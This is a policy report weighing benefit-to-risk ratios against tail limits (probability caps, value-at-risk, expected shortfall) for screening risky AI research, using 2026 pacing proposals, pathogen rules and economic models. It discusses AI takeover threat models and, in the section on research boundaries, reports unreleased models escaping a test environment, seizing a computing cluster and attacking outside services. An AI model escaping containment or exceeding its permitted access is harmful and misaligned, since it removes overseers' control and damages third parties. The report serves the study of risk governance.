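# Approving risky AI research: benefit-to-risk ratios or limits on the worst outcomes

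## What a screening rule for AI research has to decide

A screening rule for AI research is fixed in advance and determines which proposed projects may go ahead. A company's safety committee, a funding body or a government agency might apply it. The reviewers receive a proposal, such as training a stronger model or letting AI agents run experiments unsupervised, along with estimates of its possible benefits and harms. They have to approve or reject it before anyone knows whether the estimates are sound.

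A board could screen projects with either a ratio rule or a tail limit. Under a ratio rule, the board approves a project if its expected benefit divided by its expected loss is above a set number. Under a tail limit, the board refuses a project if its worst outcomes exceed a set probability or size, whatever its benefit. The rules can disagree about a very promising project with a small chance of disaster, because a large enough expected benefit would satisfy the ratio rule even if the project exceeded the tail limit. Most of the practical experience with tail limits comes from banking, where regulators have spent three decades writing and revising limits on the worst losses a bank may risk.

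### Proposals to pace AI research in 2026

The question became pressing in 2026, as AI companies handed more of their research to AI systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories, who later numbered over 1,300, included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They warned that automated research could produce systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define pacing or say which research should slow down.

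A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave a much more specific answer. The group, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, offered four tentative options. The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models. It could make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power (for example, 70 percent) on serving outside customers and a further share (25 percent) on safety research that they publish. It could forbid companies to use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. Or it could set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

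A pause, a computing quota or a waiting period restricts what companies put into research without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous a particular piece of research is. This makes such measures easy to check, but AI Futures Project regards them as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. A maximum risk level limits risk directly. It is a probability cap, the simplest tail limit, which sets the highest allowed chance of a loss of a given size or more.

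The group's example is a cap of less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, where existential risk means AI permanently disempowering humanity and possibly killing everyone. Several assessors, each with an employee's access to the company, would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. They would have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. The group worked backward to the 1 percent figure. It supposed, for illustration, that a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent without giving up the American lead over China. It then spread the 40 percent over three companies and the months of the transition.

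The group concedes that 1 percent is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Yet the group thinks companies might still find the cap extremely hard to meet because the research would be changing so fast. It favors the cap in principle because a company could stay under it by using safer but costlier methods, and could move quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But it warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, because it is hard to prove that a judgment of risk was biased.

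The assessors would also need better evidence than outsiders can now publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A cap also requires a numerical estimate of risk, and AI Futures Project notes that an earlier METR risk report did not contain one.

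In a later report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group, found the word "pacing" in the employees' statement too vague to act on and proposed an if-then version. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research, either into spreading existing AI more widely or into work that makes further automation safer. IFP argues that thresholds could bring together people who disagree about the future, because someone who doubts that research will ever speed up dramatically loses little by agreeing to a limit they expect no one to reach. However, the report sets no thresholds and leaves open, among other questions, which activities to cover. It also relies on incentives, whereas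 a strict tail limit would mean refusing the research.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related complaint about *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's longer plan for an agreement between the United States and China. It objects that the plan has "no actual decision procedures". In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company comes close to building AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American ones want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that governments sign agreements to replace such contests with something more predictable. A reply from the plan's side said that its team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness about research plus case-by-case bargaining would still be a large improvement on the present. The dispute is about bargaining between nations,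 and the critic grants that the plan has plenty of detail on how national regulators might bind companies. But the gap exists at the national level too, because someone still has to decide beforehand which projects to refuse, even if openness lets a regulator see what each one involves.

Company leaders have since proposed limits based on what a model can do rather than on an estimate of the probability of disaster. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" on measured capability and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. One of his measures is pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this score does not depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems,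 so a limit on it alone could miss much of what matters.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law based on five principles, including testing, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to a summary by the technology commentator Michael Parekh, officials could block internal training runs as well as releases, and an agency would stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a license to train. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as Parekh reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

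### What governments require now

No government currently uses a benefit-to-risk ratio or a limit on the worst outcomes to approve or refuse AI research projects. In the United States, the nearest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a one-page pact signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation. Trump's earlier executive order on AI did not make testing compulsory either. Amodei argued in June that testing should be compulsory, according to the Axios report *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

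State law goes somewhat further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The developers set any risk thresholds in those frameworks themselves, and neither law requires a company to get permission before starting a research project.

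### Loss, probability and the tail

Both kinds of rule use the same few quantities. A loss is the harm one possible outcome would do, measured on whatever scale the board uses. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, so 0.001 means one chance in a thousand. The expected loss is the sum of all the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

A hypothetical project has a 90 percent chance of causing no harm, a 9.9 percent chance of an accident that causes 10 units of harm, and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes 10,000. The accident contributes 0.099 × 10 = 0.99 to the expected harm and the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, for a total of 10.99. About nine-tenths of that total comes from the catastrophe, which will almost certainly not happen. A board that looks only at the total cannot tell this project from one that reliably causes about 11 units of harm.

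The tail is the set of rare, very large losses. The name comes from the graph of each loss's probability against its size, where the curve thins out to the right, toward the worst outcomes. A tail limit applies only to these losses.

The board has to define a catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability. This is hard for AI because a takeover would probably happen in steps. AI Futures Project points out that a late marker, such as a billion deaths, may come long after governments have lost the power to intervene. An early marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data center, would be more useful but is vaguer and may be harder to agree on. Two assessors using different markers could report very different probabilities for the same project.

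This report compares the rules using four invented projects. Project A builds an interpretability tool, which lets researchers look inside a model to see how it produces its answers. Project B tests a new training method that could yield a much stronger model. Project C runs automated research agents. Project D studies a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Each project either goes well or ends in a catastrophe that causes a loss of 10,000 units.

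| Project | Expected benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability tool | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| B: new training method | 2,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| C: automated research agents | 200 | 0.001 | 10 |
| D: study of a dangerous capability | 5 | 0.0001 | 1 |

These numbers are made up and don't describe real projects, so they are not evidence that interpretability work is ten thousand times safer than a new training method. The example also makes the board's task look easier than it is, because it puts benefits and catastrophes on one scale and states probabilities more precisely than any real assessor could. Project B has the largest benefit and the largest danger, and Project C has a tenth of B's benefit and a tenth of its danger.

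### Step risk, state risk and the boundary of research

A probability of catastrophe also needs a unit, such as per project, per month or per company. The right choice depends on whether the danger is a step risk or a state risk, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A step risk comes from making an advance, such as training a stronger model, however fast or slowly it is made. A state risk accumulates over the time spent in a situation. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk. One of his examples of a state risk is an asteroid strike, since the longer humanity remains exposed, the more likely it is to be hit.

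Project B mostly poses a step risk, because its 1 percent risk comes from training and testing the new model. Project C looks more like a state risk, because the agents could do something disastrous in any month they are running. The 0.001 in the table therefore has to cover the whole period for which the board approves them.

A monthly cap suits state risk better than step risk. Suppose Project B risks the kind of catastrophe that the AI Futures Project has in mind. If the company completes the work in one month, the project reaches the 1 percent cap by itself. If the company stretches the same work over five months and the assessors spread the risk evenly, the figure is 0.2 percent a month and the project passes, though the chance of catastrophe has not changed. Delay reduces a step risk only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026)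 makes a similar point about early calls for a pause. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, whereas extra time now would be worth a great deal. Delay also prolongs whatever state risks the world already faces.

A screening rule also has to set the limits of the board's remit. Deployment means giving a model to customers or the public. Research includes training, experiments and the use of unreleased models inside the company. The danger can begin before release. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model. A screening rule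 therefore has to apply before the training run or experiment starts, when there is the least evidence about the model.

Amodei objects to framing the choice this way because he thinks it is a mistake to picture AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and contain their systems. He is right, and a screening rule can account for this if the board scores each project together with its safeguards. The 0.01 for Project B then applies only to one design. If the applicants return with a smaller model and stronger containment, that is a new proposal with a new probability and perhaps a smaller benefit.

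## Approving research by the ratio of expected benefit to expected risk

With a threshold of 10, a board using the ratio rule would approve three of the four invented projects:

| Project | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Ratio | Net benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability tool | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9.99 | Approve |
| B: new training method | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 1,900 | Approve |
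| C: automated research agents | 200 | 10 | 20 | 190 | Approve |
| D: study of a dangerous capability | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Refuse |

A board that required only that expected benefit exceed expected loss would approve all four projects, because every ratio is above 1. The stricter threshold of 10 has the same effect as counting each unit of expected loss ten times before comparing it with expected benefit. Project D fails because its expected benefit is 5 units and its weighted loss is 10.

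Maximizing net benefit, by contrast, is a way of choosing between projects. If a company had enough computing power for only one of the four, a board that maximized net benefit would pick Project B, which has a net benefit of 1,900 units, while a board that ranked the projects by ratio would pick Project A, which has a net benefit of 9.99.

The ratio also doesn't show how large the risk is. Projects B and C both score 20, although B is ten times as likely to end in catastrophe. A project with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe would also score 20 if its expected benefit were 100,000. On the board's own scale, that benefit is worth the risk, so anyone who finds it absurd to approve the project has to reject either the scale or the rule.

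### Where the rule comes from

The case for ranking by ratio comes from the economics of fixed budgets. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, analyzed how to select public projects when resources are limited, and health economists later used their work to decide which treatments to fund. A health service with a limited budget funds the treatments that give the most health per dollar until the money runs out. A research board can likewise set a limit on total expected risk and approve the projects with the most expected benefit per unit of expected risk until it reaches that limit.

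Suppose the board will accept a total expected loss of at most R from everything it approves. Project i has expected benefit bᵢ and expected loss rᵢ, and the board can approve any fraction xᵢ of it between 0 and 1. The board's problem is to

maximize Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢxᵢ ≤ R.

The solution is to approve projects from the highest bᵢ/rᵢ to the lowest until the allowance runs out. If the board had approved a project with a ratio of 5 and refused one with a ratio of 20, it could cut the approved project back by one unit of expected loss, giving up 5 units of benefit, and use that unit for the refused project, gaining 20. Total benefit would rise by 15 units while total risk stayed the same. The board can keep making such swaps until every approved project has at least as high a ratio as every refused one.

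With R set at 105, the board would approve all of Projects A and C, then about 95 percent of Project B, for a total benefit of about 2,110. The board reaches its risk limit at a benefit-to-risk ratio of 20, so allowing one more unit of expected loss would add 20 units of benefit. The right threshold for this purpose is the ratio at which the board reaches that limit.

This argument depends on several assumptions that often fail in AI research, including that projects are divisible. A company can run fewer research agents, but 95 percent of a training method may be worth nothing. If the board must approve each project whole, the best choice under the same limit of 105 is A, B and D, with a benefit of 2,015 and an expected loss of 101.01. The board would then choose Project D, with a ratio of 5, over Project C, with a ratio of 20, because the whole of C does not fit under the limit alongside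 A and B.

The method also works only if the losses from separate projects can be added together. If Project B produces a stronger model and Project C then uses it to run the research agents, C becomes more dangerous than it was when the board scored it alone. Safety research can instead make other projects less dangerous. If the interpretability tool from Project A cut B's chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would remove 10 units of expected loss, far more than the 0.01 that Project A adds. Project A's net expected loss, the denominator of its ratio, would then be negative, so the ratio would have no useful meaning.

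Finally, there has to be a limit on total risk, which a fixed threshold doesn't provide. If ten companies each proposed a project like B, all ten would pass, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent if the projects were independent. A board might defend a fixed threshold without a limit by saying that it knows from some other source how much benefit justifies a given risk. It would then have to explain how that amount was determined, and the economic models below are attempts to do so.

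### Ethics boards and pathogen research

Some existing reviews of risky research weigh benefits against risks without calculating a ratio. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. Under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, the risks to participants must be "reasonable in relation to" the benefits expected for them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so board members must use their judgment.

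The board must also check that the researchers have minimized the risks. Under a rule based only on the ratio, a project with a ratio of 50 would pass even if an easy design change could halve its risk. The regulation also caps the risk of some studies. When a study offers a child no direct benefit, an ordinary board can approve at most a minor increase over minimal risk.

The Common Rule would be a poor model for AI research in one respect, because boards that follow it must disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. That may be sensible for protecting the people in a drug trial, but most of the danger in Project D comes from what somebody might later do with the findings.

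Reviews of pathogen research do consider harm to outsiders. The most disputed work is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent in ways that may help it spread or cause worse disease. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) recounts how US policy on it has changed. The Obama administration paused some of this research in 2014. In 2017 the first Trump administration let funding resume, provided that a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. The Biden administration issued a new framework in 2024 to clarify which experiments needed that review. Critics complained throughout that the policies failed to restrict the most dangerous work.

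The current policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaced those rules in July 2026. It moves much of the weighing of benefits against risks from individual projects to whole categories of research. Agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The government banned funding for such work because it judged that the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks. But under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, so benefits can still affect what falls under the ban.

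Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. An independent federal panel then has about 90 days to confirm that the project doesn't meet the banned definition and recommend whether to fund it. Officials can request a faster review, lasting at most 30 days, for work that responds to a declared health emergency or is critical to national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. This condition requires a benefit-to-risk ratio above 1, though the policy gives no method for calculating the benefits or the risks.

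Under the policy's definition, a project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of creating a far deadlier virus could therefore go unreviewed, even though that small chance might account for nearly all of its expected loss.

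The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy could prohibit research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease, and told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This objection is fair for any screening rule, because refusing a project can also lead to deaths. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

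The system is still being built. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Until the guidance and reviews are in place, an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force. The ban does not cover purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A White House group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

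### The dual-useness ratio

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have an informal version of the ratio rule. Much of their work also makes AI more capable or profitable, and so may bring dangerous systems closer. Their "dual-useness ratio" compares how much a piece of research improves the chance that advanced AI goes well with how much it speeds up AI's arrival.

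The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers have argued about whether this is alignment or capabilities work. On the dual-useness view it is both, and the criticism is that it sped up capabilities too much for the safety it provided. It helped make chatbots good enough to sell, but may do much less to control a system smarter than its developers.

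The ratio is useful because it shows how much better one project is than another, instead of giving each a yes-or-no label. But its two sides have different units, such as percentage points of safety and months of lost time, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning. A board could use the ratio to rank projects, but to approve them it would also have to decide how much safety a month is worth. Someone hired to do alignment research at an AI company who can't find a project with a good ratio may be tempted to settle for one that is just good enough to defend to friends. Applicants under any ratio rule also have a reason to inflate their estimates of the benefits.

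### How much risk the economic models allow

Economists have tried to work out what the price of risk should be. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, did this for AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and brings a probability δ of human extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

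g/δ ≥ v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This is a ratio rule. The left side is the benefit of AI per unit of extinction risk, and the right side is the threshold.

For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, which gives a threshold of roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10 and society should use it, but if the risk is 2 percent, the ratio drops to 5 and society should not start. Both risk figures are illustrative, and both are well within the range of expert disagreement.

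The threshold also rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while their lives become more valuable in dollar terms. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of γ. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent and γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent.

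A richer version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI, which makes it a step risk. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI would bring:

| Curvature γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
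| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth is only a little better than very fast growth. But halving the death rate in the model would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which would give people much more reason to gamble. A board that used this reasoning would have to ask whether a project offered more wealth or fewer deaths before it could estimate the benefit.

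Approving research by this ratio also requires deciding whose attitude to risk counts. Jones suggests in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more risk than people in rich ones, since extra income would help them more.

Jones's model treats the certain death of 10 percent of people as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a model of AI takeover. If nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer never to build AI that surpasses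 people at all valuable work. This conclusion reverses only if utility can rise without limit.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI will be developed and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

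Jones's main calculation assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, that half of this risk is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, and with no weight given to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

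These results give a board some reason to favor safety research, but they don't show which safety projects work. The effectiveness of the spending is an assumption, and a third of the runs show how much the results depend on it.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) asks a similar question about science in general. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does, on average, about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science might also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. The analysis leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because most AI work happens in companies outside academic science.

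In a simple version of the model, a parent can delay all science by one year. The delay would spare the child and grandchild one year of exposure to engineered pandemics, but the grandchild would lose a year of scientific progress. Clancy estimates this progress would raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. Because two people bear the risk and only one benefits, the break-even risk is half the total gain, or about 0.2 percent a year. More detailed versions give somewhat lower figures.

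Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting near-term events, and the rest were subject experts. The superforecasters' answers imply an added risk of death of about 0.002 percent a year, and the experts' answers about 0.04 percent. Both are below the break-even level of 0.2 percent, so the expected benefits of science exceed the expected risks under either forecast. Dividing the break-even level by each forecast gives a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 100 for the superforecasters but only 5 for the experts. A board that required positive net benefit would approve in either case, while one that required a ratio of at least 10 would approve only if it accepted the superforecasters' estimate.

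The answer is much less certain once extinction is included. The experts' estimates of extinction risk are about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, if the experts' estimates are right, the expected harm of faster science exceeds its expected benefit for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' estimates, but only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity, and no one has a track record of predicting extinction.

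It may also be impossible to apply such estimates project by project. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is impossible to "separate the lions from the lambs". If that is true of AI, much of a project's benefit and harm will come from later work that its reviewers cannot foresee. Clancy replies that delaying the harmful techniques by even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

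### When the expected loss is infinite

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument, known as the dismal theorem, concerns risks with fat tails, where the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing 10 units, and each loss ten times larger is half as likely. A loss of 100 then has a probability of 0.5 percent, a loss of 1,000 a probability of 0.25 percent, and so on. These losses contribute 0.1, 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and so on to the expected loss. Each contribution is five times the one before, so the expected loss is infinite.

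Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. Nobody has enough data to know how variable the climate system is, and allowing for this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes much more likely than under a standard bell curve. He also assumed, as economists commonly do, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption to secure a little more in the future.

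A ratio rule doesn't work when the expected loss is infinite. Any finite benefit divided by infinity is zero, so the board would have to refuse every such project, however promising. If refusing the project also left the world exposed to a fat-tailed danger, such as a natural pandemic that the research might have prevented, both choices would have infinite expected losses, so the board could not compare them.

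The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Taken literally, that function implies that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of zero consumption. Robert Pindyck similarly argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to rise without limit. With a cap, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

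Weitzman anticipated part of this. His paper keeps the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on survival. But the answer grows without limit as that minimum gets lower, and nobody knows what the minimum should be.

The replies are convincing that the loss need not be infinite. Human extinction would be a finite loss if each life has a finite value and the number of future lives is limited, and Jones's models rely on a finite value of life. But a board still has to choose a number for the loss. If it set the loss from a catastrophe in the invented projects at 100,000 units instead of 10,000, perhaps to include more future generations, Projects B and C would each score 2 and only Project A would pass.

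## Three ways to limit the worst outcomes: probability caps, value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A board can avoid putting an exact size on a catastrophe if it limits only the chance of one. It chooses a loss L and a maximum probability q, and refuses any project for which

P(X ≥ L) > q,

where X is the project's loss, which nobody knows yet when the board decides. This is a probability cap. If L is 10,000 units and q is 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000, the board refuses Projects B and C, whose chances of catastrophe are 0.01 and 0.001, and approves A and D. Under the ratio rule with a threshold of 10, the board approved B and C and refused D, so the two rules agree only about Project A.

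Banks measure their worst losses in two other ways, value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). A VaR limit is a probability cap in another form, while an ES limit also depends on how large the worst losses are.

### Probability caps in practice

Regulators in several dangerous industries already use probability caps. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

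American state laws on AI specify a size of loss but no maximum probability. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of performance. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and don't specify the likelihood and severity of harm.

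Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set their capability thresholds. They advise against letting a risk limit settle a decision by itself, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A board that adopted a strict tail limit would go against this advice.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a probability cap in a proposed system for monitoring AI after release. The system is meant to keep the chance of exceeding a set risk budget below a small threshold. But they define risk as expected harm, so the cap limits the chance that expected harm exceeds the budget, not the chance of a catastrophe.

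### Value-at-risk

The VaR is the loss that a project will not exceed with a stated confidence. Suppose a project has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and the board lists them from the smallest loss to the largest. The 97.5 percent VaR is the 975th loss on the list, because 97.5 percent of the outcomes are no worse than that. For any confidence level α,

VaR(α) = the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ α.

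Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain why a limit on VaR is equivalent to a probability cap. For any loss z,

VaR(α) ≤ z if and only if P(X > z) ≤ 1 − α.

For example, a rule that the 99.95 percent VaR may not exceed 1,000 units is the same as a rule that the chance of losing more than 1,000 units may not exceed 0.05 percent. The board sets a probability cap by choosing a loss and limiting its probability, and a VaR limit by choosing a probability and limiting the loss. In Stony Brook University's *Case study background and problem formulations*, which used ten investments and 1,000 scenarios, the highest return available under a probability cap was the same as under the matching VaR limit.

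VaR can miss rare catastrophes if the confidence level is too low. All four invented projects have a 97.5 percent VaR of zero, so a board that relied on this measure would find no risk in any of them. Even for Project B, the list of 1,000 outcomes has 990 zeros before the ten losses of 10,000, so the 975th entry is zero.

Banks used a 99 percent VaR under the international banking rules called Basel II (Danielsson 2025, *Risk Regulations*). Project B's VaR is zero at that level, but it would jump to 10,000 if the project's chance of catastrophe rose from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. At 99.95 percent, the VaR is 10,000 for Projects B and C and zero for A and D, so any limit below 10,000 gives the same decisions as the probability cap of 0.0005. A research board could therefore use VaR, but it would need a much higher confidence level than banks used under Basel II.

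VaR can also mislead when it is above zero. The project in the earlier example has a 9.9 percent chance of an accident with a loss of 10 units and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. Its 97.5 percent VaR is 10, the loss from the accident, and would still be 10 if the loss from the catastrophe were a billion.

### Expected shortfall

The ES is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. For the 97.5 percent ES, the board averages the last 25 losses on its list of 1,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast the two measures by pointing out that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst cases, while ES is the expected loss in them. They find it strange that VaR is the more common measure in finance. In general,

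ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

This formula averages the VaR over every confidence level from α to 100 percent. Many authors call this measure conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

Project C's list has 999 zeros and one loss of 10,000. Its worst 25 outcomes are therefore one catastrophe and 24 harmless results, and their average loss is 400. Project B's worst 25 include ten catastrophes and have an average loss of 4,000.

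The same reasoning works for any project that either causes no harm or ends in a single catastrophe of size C with probability p. If p is below 2.5 percent, the worst 2.5 percent of cases consist of the catastrophe, with probability p, and harmless outcomes, with probability 0.025 − p. So

ES = [p × C + (0.025 − p) × 0] / 0.025 = pC/0.025 = 40pC.

The expected loss is pC, so the ES is 40 times the expected loss. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) derives the same formula for a bond that either pays in full or loses its whole value. If p is 2.5 percent or more, all of the worst cases are catastrophes, and the ES is C. The VaR stays at zero up to and including p = 2.5 percent, then jumps to C.

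The table compares an ES cap of 200 with the probability cap of 0.0005. In the last row, Project D's loss increases from 10,000 to 100,000 while its probability stays the same.

| Project | 97.5% VaR | 97.5% ES | Probability cap of 0.0005 | ES cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability tool | 0 | 0.4 | Pass | Pass |
| B: new training method | 0 | 4,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| C: automated research agents | 0 | 400 | Refuse | Refuse |
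| D: study of a dangerous capability | 0 | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| D with a loss of 100,000 | 0 | 400 | Pass | Refuse |

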